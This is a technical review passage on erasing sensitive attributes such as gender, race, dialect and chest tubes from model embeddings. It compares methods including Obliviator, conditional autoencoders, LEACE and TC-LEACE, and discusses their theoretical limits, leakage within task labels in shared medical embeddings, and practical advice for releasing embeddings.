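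After each round, the researchers trained ten nonlinear probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines) and recorded the best result. They plotted it against task accuracy to show how much accuracy was lost with each further step of erasure. They used biographies from Bias in Bios and the dialect tweets, with sentiment and mentions as tasks. In every setting with BERT representations, Obliviator reduced the probes' accuracy to about that of always guessing the larger group. With the best earlier method, probe accuracy on a BERT fine-tuned for the task remained 12 points above that level for mentions, 13 for sentiment and 14 for biographies. With frozen BERT and no task labels, it remained 12, 9 and 8 points above, respectively. Obliviator also had the higher task accuracy at every level of leakage.

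On biographies, erasure reduced profession accuracy about as much with GPT-2 as with BERT, but less with the more capable LLaMA (one billion parameters) and DeepSeek (seven billion). With DeepSeek and task labels, full erasure reduced accuracy only slightly. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss reflects how a particular model has mixed gender with profession, and isn't necessarily a fact about the world. They attribute the smaller loss to better separation of gender from profession in the newer models. But those models also have longer representations (2,048 and 4,096 numbers, compared with 768 for BERT and GPT-2), and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

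Another experiment, which bears directly on joint balancing, varied how closely dialect and sentiment were linked in the dialect tweets. It used DeepMoji representations and no task labels. The table shows sentiment accuracy before erasure and after the best dialect probe's accuracy had fallen to 65% and then 55%. The last two columns give the gap in true-positive rates between the dialects.

| Dialects in each class | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, probe at 65% | Accuracy, probe at 55% | Gap, before | Gap, probe at 55% |
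|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% | 0.136 | 0.091 |
| 60/40 | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% | 0.241 | 0.105 |
| 70/30 | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% | 0.321 | 0.092 |
| 80/20 | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% | 0.382 | 0.092 |

Removing most of the dialect signal lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on balanced tweets, but by nearly 15 points, to 57.8%, on the most skewed ones. With two classes, a classifier that accurate is of little use. Balancing may not keep an attribute out of a representation, but here it made it possible to remove most of the attribute with little loss of accuracy.

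### Giving the attribute to the decoder

Simai and colleagues found a simpler way to protect the remaining information. They train an encoder that turns the representation X into a code R of 512 numbers, and a decoder that tries to reconstruct X from the code *and* the attribute. The loss has two terms:

average of ‖X − decoder(R, Z)‖² + λ · HSIC(R, Z)

The decoder receives the person's gender separately, so the code only needs to contain the other information required to reconstruct the input. In the example with the ring, the code could be the direction from the centre. The decoder would multiply it by 1 for women and by 3 for men, and reconstruct every point exactly.

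The proof that this is the right objective takes three steps. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains once Z is known.

1. If the code is computed from X and independent of Z, the information it holds about X is I(X;R) = H(X|Z) − H(X|R,Z).
2. The data fix the first term. Keeping as much information as possible therefore means making the second term small, so that the code and the attribute together determine X.
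3. If the decoder reconstructs X perfectly, the second term is zero. The code then holds H(X|Z) bits about X, and no other code computed from X and independent of Z can hold more.

Simai and colleagues call such a code perfectly guarded against nonlinear classifiers. Independence alone makes the attribute unpredictable, while reconstruction only shows that the edit has removed nothing unnecessary. The theorem assumes independence, but the training minimises an estimate of HSIC on a finite sample and may not get it to zero. The researchers say that the guarantee applies only to codes that meet the conditions and does not predict what training will produce.

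They also assume that the rest of the representation, which they call U, is independent of the attribute. Biographies violate this assumption. If most nurses are women, a code that reveals who is a nurse also reveals something about gender, so it can't keep all of U and be independent of gender. To test how much this matters, the researchers made artificial data with three hidden factors and tied one of them more and more closely to the attribute. Probes for the attribute stayed at chance throughout. The two unrelated factors remained almost perfectly readable, while the related one gradually became less readable as the link grew stronger.

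A code can keep all the information and still work poorly for the task. Suppose the encoder gives female doctors the same code as male nurses, female nurses the same code as male teachers, and so on around the list. The code is independent of gender, and a decoder that also knows the gender can reconstruct everything, but someone who sees only the code has two equally likely professions to choose from. The theorem doesn't exclude such a code. For a related result, Simai and colleagues add the condition that no relabelling of U leaves its probabilities unchanged. That condition fails here because the four professions are equally common.

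In practice the code remained useful. The table shows profession accuracy on biographies after erasure. In each row, both methods have about the same gender accuracy. Always guessing the larger group would get gender right 53.7% of the time.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession, conditional autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% unsupervised, 61% supervised |
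| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

On BERT, the autoencoder beat supervised Obliviator by 13 points without using any profession labels. The loss compared with the unedited representation was between six and seven points. These figures somewhat overstate how well both methods perform, because Simai and colleagues trained each one five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. The figures only partly support the claim about more capable models. Obliviator's range on DeepSeek starts at 50%, below its worst result on BERT, and the LLaMA figures come from an earlier stage of erasure, when gender could still be predicted well above chance.

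The decoder can also take the code of a woman's biography with the label "man" and produce the representation of a man's biography with otherwise similar content. A gender classifier trained on ordinary BERT representations predicted "man" for 99.9% of these converted representations, while a profession classifier was still right 78.2% of the time. Researchers could compare the original and converted representations to test whether a classifier's decisions depend on gender, much as they change names on résumés.

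### What full erasure must cost

The bound in the proof holds for any kind of edit. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives it for representations that take finitely many values, each found in only one group. A code that keeps more than H(X|Z) bits about X must reveal at least the excess in information about Z. The eight points in the example carry three bits, two for profession and one for gender. A code can keep two bits without revealing anything about gender, but one that keeps 2.5 bits must reveal at least half a bit.

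When the groups' distributions are the same up to relabelling, the paper's method reaches the bound by matching each value in one group with an equally likely value in the other. If every value is equally likely, any one-to-one matching reaches the bound, including one that pairs female doctors with male nurses. If the distributions differ, some values must share a code and information is lost. The method also requires the probability of each representation, which is hard to estimate for lists of thousands of numbers.

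Zhao and Gordon proved in 2019 that removing an attribute also limits accuracy on the task itself when the label is more common in one group than in the other. In tweets with the 80/20 skew, 80% of those in one dialect are cheerful and 20% of those in the other. If a representation contains no information about dialect, a classifier using it must predict "cheerful" for the same share q of tweets in each dialect. It then gets at least |0.8 − q| of the first group wrong and at least |q − 0.2| of the second. Whatever q is, these add up to at least 0.6, so with groups of equal size the classifier can be right at most 70% of the time, whichever erasure method is used.

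On balanced tweets, the same calculation gives a minimum error of zero, which helps to explain why Obliviator lost so little accuracy there and so much on the skewed tweets. Akbari and colleagues say the difference arises because skewed samples give biased estimates of the true dependence, but even with a perfect estimate, erasure would have reduced accuracy on the skewed tweets.

### Why passing every probe is not proof

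In one of Akbari and colleagues' experiments, a single-step encoder left the attribute in its representations, but in a form that was hard for neural probes to learn. The probes did no better than chance, which would normally count as successful removal. A support vector machine with a very narrow kernel recovered the attribute about 80% of the time from the same representations, and the neural probes matched that accuracy when the researchers reduced the number of dimensions and trained them again.

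The autoencoder's codes show a milder version of this. On the mention tweets, where chance is 50.1%, a neural probe with four hidden layers predicted dialect with 52.9% accuracy, and a classifier that compares each tweet with the most similar ones reached 57.3%.

Someone who knows how the edit works may recover even more of the information it was meant to remove. Simai and colleagues showed this with a different attribute, whether a prompt is toxic. After an edit that matches the means and covariances of the toxic and non-toxic groups, new probes detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy. The edit is invertible, and when the researchers undid it, probes reached 84.9%, so the first figure understated the leakage.

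They also tested whether their codes were independent of dialect without training a probe. They computed HSIC on held-out tweets, shuffled the dialect labels 500 times, and checked whether the real labels gave a higher value than nearly all the shuffled ones. They repeated this on 20 separate samples of each size. If the codes were independent, about one sample in 20 would show a significant link by chance.

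| Representation | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, either task | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Code, mention tweets | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Code, sentiment tweets | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The codes looked independent of dialect with 1,000 tweets, but at least half of the samples showed a dependence with 5,000. The edit had weakened the link, reducing HSIC by a factor of at least 67, but had not removed it. Whether the remaining link matters depends partly on how many labelled examples an attacker can collect.

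## Embeddings shared with others and leakage within task classes, 2022 to 2026

How much a leftover trace of gender or race matters depends on who can see the embeddings. Hospitals doing joint research can share embeddings instead of X-rays, since embeddings take up less space and recipients can train small classifiers on them with little compute. A system that summarises documents may also store its intermediate vectors for search or monitoring, sometimes under looser access rules than the documents.

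Anyone who receives a diagnostic network's embeddings can train a probe on them to infer individual patients' race, even if the network ignores race completely. The recipient only needs to know the race of some of the patients, which a hospital in a joint project could look up in its own records. The probe that earlier studies used to learn indirectly about a model's decisions thus becomes a method of attack. The dispute over whether X-ray models act on the race they encode hardly matters once embeddings are shared.

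Stadler and colleagues connect the problem to *purpose limitation*, the rule in European data protection law against using data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. Someone who sends a company a representation of their face to prove their identity has not agreed to let the company infer their race.

### Race and gender in the vectors of a summarising model

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, as it read a patient's hospital notes and wrote a summary of the stay. They examined two vectors that such a system might store, both computed before the model writes anything. One is the hidden representation of the last input token, and the other is the average of the hidden representations of all input tokens, which is similar to the vectors that search systems use.

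To protect the last-token vector, they attached an adversary to it with gradient reversal, as in the 2018 tweet experiments. They froze the original model and trained only a small set of added weights. They then trained new probes on both vectors. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes for race (five equally large groups) and gender (two).

| Vector | Attribute | Chance | Unprotected | Adversary on the last token |
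|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Race | 20% | about 23% | 20.3% |
| Average | Race | 20% | about 32% | about 32% |
| Last token | Gender | 50% | 76.9% | 70.0% |
| Average | Gender | 50% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

Protecting the last-token vector did almost nothing to protect the average. Someone who tested only the last-token vector would have reported that race was gone, but the average still revealed some information about race and nearly everyone's gender. The average draws on every word in the notes, so it can combine many weak clues, and probably some strong ones such as "he" and "she". When Liu and colleagues attached a stronger adversary to the average itself, a race probe still reached at least 30.8% on the validation data.

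The last-token vector contained little about race in the first place, so the race result is less impressive than it looks. The adversary had only about three points to remove for race, while for gender it removed seven of 27. Simpler methods may also have been enough for race. Deleting the 100 main directions of variation from finished last-token vectors left a linear probe at 20.5% and a nonlinear one at 21.2%. With 2,500 test examples, each figure is uncertain by about 1.6 points, so the experiment can't show that adversarial training did better.

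The protection also faded with further training. The probe's accuracy was 20.3% for the version saved after 1,200 steps, which the researchers chose using separate validation data, but it was back up to 22.7% after 2,000 steps. Telling the original model to stay neutral about demographics didn't help. The probe's accuracy remained at 23.4%, and 46% of the summaries contained words such as "race" or "ethnicity", mostly taken from the instruction.

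Anyone who can read the summaries can learn more about a patient's race from them than from the embeddings. A classifier trained on the protected model's summaries predicted race with 29.9% accuracy, and one trained on summaries written by doctors reached 29.8%. The summaries rarely mentioned a racial group explicitly, so most of the clues must be in other parts of the patients' histories.

### What the label gives away by itself

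A recipient may also be able to guess an attribute without the embedding. If most nurses in a dataset are women, the label "nurse" is already a good clue to a person's gender. Statisticians use the term *imputation* for filling in a missing value from other information about a person.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, showed that privacy research had often confused what a model leaks about its training data with what an attacker could infer from knowledge of the population alone. Earlier papers had reported attacks that use a trained model to infer a sensitive attribute of people in its training data. Jayaraman and Evans compared these attacks with an attacker who had the same knowledge of the population but no access to the model, and the earlier attacks did no better.

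They then varied how much the attacker knew. The attacker had to pick out Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records, and the table gives the share of correct answers among the 100 patients the attacker was most confident about.

| Attacker | 5,000 known records | 50 known records |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the model | 62% | 24% |
| Can query the model | 60% | 33% |
| Can inspect the model's neurons | 64% | 50% |

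When the attacker had 5,000 records, the model added little to what the attacker could infer without it. With only 50 records, access to the model's neurons doubled the attacker's success rate, because the model had learned patterns in the population that the attacker had too little data to find. Imputation can therefore harm people too, and a model can make it easier, but an embedding isn't responsible for everything a recipient can infer.

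For a task label and an attribute with two values each, the most that the label alone can reveal has a simple formula. Let β be the difference between the groups in how common the label is. In the 1,000 unbalanced photographs from the beginning, 60% of the women and 20% of the men are cooking, so β is 0.4. Now draw a woman and a man at random and guess that whoever is cooking is the woman. With a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, only the woman is cooking and the guess is right. With a probability of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, only the man is cooking and it is wrong. In the remaining 44% of pairs the label doesn't distinguish them, which counts as half right. The AUROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70, and in general it is

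0.5 + |β|/2.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls this the *imputation ceiling*. Joint balancing makes β zero and lowers the ceiling to 0.5. Wang and colleagues measured the same idea as an accuracy in 2018 and called it dataset leakage.

Imputation can reveal information that people didn't expect to share. Stadler and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between the labels "attractive" and "male" in a collection of labelled faces. A person who lets a service rate their attractiveness therefore also reveals something about their gender, however carefully the service handles the embedding.

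### Hidden until the label is known

*Conditional leakage* is what an embedding reveals beyond the task label. He and colleagues measure it by computing the AUROC only from pairs of people with the same task label. The label can't distinguish the people in such a pair, so an embedding that reveals nothing more than the label gives an AUROC of 0.5.

An attack on the embeddings as a whole can completely miss leakage within task classes. The first section described a number that equals 1 for women cooking and men not cooking, and 0 for everybody else. This number is the *exclusive or* of gender and label. On balanced photographs, no probe can predict gender from it with accuracy above 0.5, and the imputation ceiling is also 0.5, but a recipient who also has the labels can work out every person's gender.

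People who share embeddings for training usually send the labels too, so a recipient can use both to infer gender. Even without the labels, a recipient who can guess them correctly 90% of the time gets gender right 90% of the time. Nonlinear guardedness, the strongest guarantee that the erasure methods aim for, doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the attribute unpredictable from the embedding alone.

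### Why the two goals conflict

He et al. proved that the attribute cannot be removed both from the dataset as a whole and within each task label if label and attribute are associated and a linear classifier can still detect the label.

A classifier might compute a score from the embedding of each of the same 1,000 photographs. The third column of the table shows a score that reveals only the label.

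| Photographs | Number | Reveals only the label | Same average for women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 300 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Men cooking | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Women not cooking | 200 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Men not cooking | 400 | 0 | 0 |

The first score averages 0.6 among women and 0.2 among men, only because more of the women are cooking. This violates linear guardedness, which requires equal averages. One way to satisfy it is to subtract 0.4 from every woman's score, which gives the last column and an average of 0.2 for both groups.

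Ranking all 1,000 people by this new score, with low values meaning "woman", gives an AUROC of only 0.52, well below the ceiling of 0.70, so the edit has hidden gender overall. But it has made gender readable within each label. Among the people cooking, every woman now scores lower than every man, and the same is true among the others.

The general proof uses a standard identity for covariances. Let q be the share of examples with label 1, and let H be the representation. For each label y, let c_y be the covariance of H with the attribute among examples with that label, ρ_y the share of women among them, and μ_y their mean representation. Then

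Cov(H,Z) = (1 − q)·c₀ + q·c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The first two terms measure the gender information in the representation within each label, and the last measures the gender information that comes through the label. LEACE makes the left side zero. If both the share of women and the mean representation differ between labels, the last term is not zero, so c₀ and c₁ can't both be zero.

The same conflict applies to the nonlinear methods. On skewed data, a code that is fully independent of gender but still contains information about the label must reveal gender to anyone who knows the label. The conflict also applies to SPLINCE, which is designed to preserve the covariance with the label.

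Joint balancing makes ρ₁ equal to ρ₀, so the last term of the identity disappears. Removing the attribute within each label then also removes it from the whole dataset, at least for linear classifiers. But a hospital that releases its patients' embeddings can't always choose them so that diagnosis and attribute are independent.

### The price for the task

The last column of the table shows where global erasure hurts the task. The gap in scores between women who are cooking and men who are not has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, so random variation will more often put them in the wrong order. These pairs make up half of all pairs in which one person is cooking and the other is not. The gap between men who are cooking and women who are not has grown to 1.4, but those pairs make up only a twelfth of the total.

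He and colleagues turned this into a forecast. Assume that the scores in each cell follow bell curves of equal width, and that before the edit a classifier distinguishes cooking from not cooking with an AUROC of 0.90 in every comparison. For the common pairs, the AUROC after the edit is

Φ((1 − β) · Φ⁻¹(0.90)) = 0.78,

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For the rare pairs, a plus sign replaces the minus and the result is 0.96. Weighting all the pairs gives 0.84, a loss of about 0.06. A hospital can make this estimate before it edits anything.

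### Erasing within each label

The researchers' own method, task-conditional LEACE or TC-LEACE, aims only at what the label doesn't already reveal:

1. Within each task label, compute the covariance between the representation and the attribute. With two labels, this gives two directions.
2. Whiten the data, remove both directions, and undo the whitening, as LEACE does with its single direction.
3. Apply the resulting edit to every embedding. Fitting it takes both labels and attributes, but applying it takes neither.

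On the data used for fitting, no linear classifier can then use the embedding to predict the attribute among people with the same label. What remains overall is

Cov(H′,Z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) · Cov(H′,Y),

where H′ is the edited representation. This is exactly the association that an embedding would have if it revealed nothing but the label. In the table, it allows the score in the third column.

The main test was to detect a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The attribute was whether the X-ray showed a chest tube, rather than gender or race. Doctors insert chest tubes to drain air or fluid, so a visible tube is a sign of treatment. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of the others, so β was 0.77 and the ceiling 0.886. He and colleagues fitted the erasers, trained the attackers and tested them on different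 patients. The figures in the table are AUROCs for RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays.

| Measure | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
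| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, far above the 0.578 that the researchers had set as the limit for noise. Neither of the usual audits detected this leakage. A linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data got exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. The attacker without the diagnosis got 0.804, below the ceiling, which suggests that the embeddings reveal no more than the diagnosis does. A score above the ceiling proves conditional leakage, but a lower score doesn't rule it out.

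Anyone relying on the usual audit would also have picked the wrong method. In that audit, TC-LEACE appears to leak more than LEACE (0.857 against 0.804), but within diagnoses the two leak equally. The gap comes from information that anyone could infer from the diagnosis.

TC-LEACE clearly preserved task performance better with linear classifiers, reducing their AUROC by only 0.042, compared with 0.176 for LEACE. After LEACE, a linear classifier was worse at detecting a pneumothorax in patients with a tube than in untreated ones, the shift expected from the cooking example. But a recipient who trains a small neural network loses little AUROC with either method (0.021 or 0.015), so the advantage matters mostly to recipients who use only linear models.

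Neither eraser protected patients well, since the within-diagnosis attack still scored about 0.77 after either one. The comparison also rests on few images with a tube but no pneumothorax, with only 34 in each test set and about 100 for fitting the erasers. With the two other encoders tested, the within-diagnosis attack scored 0.025 and 0.023 higher after TC-LEACE than after LEACE.

A third method, which subtracts a regression's prediction from each embedding as Kim and colleagues did, increased the leakage. A neural network's AUROC for predicting the tube within diagnoses rose from 0.877 on the unedited embeddings to 0.944. In the cooking example, the same step subtracted 0.4 from every woman's score, which marked her as a woman.

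### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

To see how far this generalises, He and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA with four general-purpose encoders and 85 pairs of labels, such as smiling (the task) and high cheekbones (the attribute). They held out all images of the people used for testing. The values of β ranged from 0 to 0.684.

After LEACE, a linear probe again scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On new people, linear attackers scored 0.54 to 0.55, and small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. Among people with the same task label, the best attackers kept 91.5% to 97.3% of the advantage over chance that they had on unedited embeddings.

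The forecast of the loss on pairs from different groups was accurate here, with an average error of about 0.003. On the X-rays it was too high, at 0.146 compared with an actual loss of 0.128, because the edit equalised the averages only approximately for new patients.

TC-LEACE reduced that loss by about two thirds in the third of label pairs with the strongest association. It made little difference in the middle third and was very slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third, where it removes two directions and there is almost nothing to preserve. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant on the test the researchers had chosen in advance, after correction for 12 tests. The method is worth using when the label and attribute are closely linked, as with chest tubes, but otherwise has little benefit for the task.

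### A different attack

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari found that patients whose demographics an encoder represents strongly are no more vulnerable to *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a patient's X-ray was used to train a classifier. Being in the training set can be sensitive in itself, for example if everyone in it had a particular disease. But the attack doesn't try to infer the patient's race, sex or age, so the finding is less reassuring about leakage of those attributes than the title may suggest.

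They trained small classifiers for chest diseases on top of three frozen encoders. For each setting they trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of 10,500 patients, so that every patient was in the training data of exactly 100. They then compared how confidently the classifiers gave the right labels for a patient's X-ray with and without that patient in their training data. A larger difference means the patient is more vulnerable.

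To measure how strongly the embeddings encoded each patient's sex, race and age group, the researchers used a linear probe and recorded the probability it gave to the right answer. On CheXpert, they tested 72 combinations of attribute, encoder, classifier and random starting point. After they accounted for other patient features, the correlation between encoding strength and vulnerability never exceeded 0.035 in either direction. The confidence intervals all lay within ±0.1, which is evidence that any link is small. On a second dataset, the only exceptions were six results for age, in which strongly encoded patients were less vulnerable.

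The likely reason is that the attack depends on what a classifier memorises about individuals. A patient shares her sex and age group with thousands of others, so a classifier doesn't need her X-ray to learn what such patients look like. Patients with many findings, rare findings or few similar patients in the data were easier to detect, although these features left most of the variation unexplained. The attack was also much more successful when the classifier was trained for longer. On RAD-DINO embeddings, its AUROC rose from 0.694 against a neural network trained for five passes through the data to 0.907 after 30 passes, while the network's accuracy on new patients stayed the same.

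For sex, the correlation is a weak test with RAD-DINO. Its embeddings encoded sex strongly for nearly every patient, so there were hardly any weakly encoded patients to compare with. The encoding of race and age varied more between patients, and the result was the same.

An experiment with LEACE supports the same conclusion. The membership attack on the longest-trained network scored 0.907 before sex, race and age were erased and 0.913 afterward. Erasure did change the diagnoses. With BiomedCLIP, another medical encoder, classifiers had called ill patients healthy more often among patients under 40 than in the largest age group, and erasure reduced the gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points.

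Removing demographic information doesn't protect people from membership inference, and their demographics can still be exposed when membership inference is limited. After LEACE, a nonlinear probe could still predict sex from the RAD-DINO embeddings with an AUROC of 0.994. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* adds a third risk, that somebody links several scans to the same person, and warns that reducing this risk may leave other sensitive information in place.

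### Advice for releasing embeddings

He and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both end with practical recommendations. Together with the other results, they suggest the following for somebody who wants to release embeddings for a particular task:

1. **Test the vectors that recipients will actually get.** A test of another layer, another way of averaging or an earlier version of the model doesn't count. If training continues, the test has to be repeated.

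2. **Attack them with the labels in hand.** Compute the imputation ceiling, then train linear and nonlinear attackers that know the task label, and report their success separately for each label. An average can hide one group of patients whose attribute is easy to read.

3. **Decide what recipients are allowed to infer.** If they may know the diagnosis, hiding what the diagnosis implies only damages the task, and erasure within labels is the better choice. If they must not learn the attribute even indirectly, the task will suffer whatever the method. Stadler and colleagues add that a service could check which sensitive attributes its task label gives away and tell its users.

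4. **Fit the eraser on the embeddings to be released.** This is possible when the owner knows everyone's label and attribute. In the chest-tube data, it brought a linear attacker within diagnoses down to chance with TC-LEACE (0.502 and 0.483), compared with 0.564 and 0.530 for LEACE. A neural network still reached 0.655. Every combination of label and attribute needs enough examples, because the method estimates a separate direction for each label.

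5. **Limit access as well.** TC-LEACE offers no guarantee against nonlinear attackers, and He and colleagues did not build a version that does. Where such attackers are a concern, they recommend access restrictions and data use agreements, or nonlinear erasure that works within each label.
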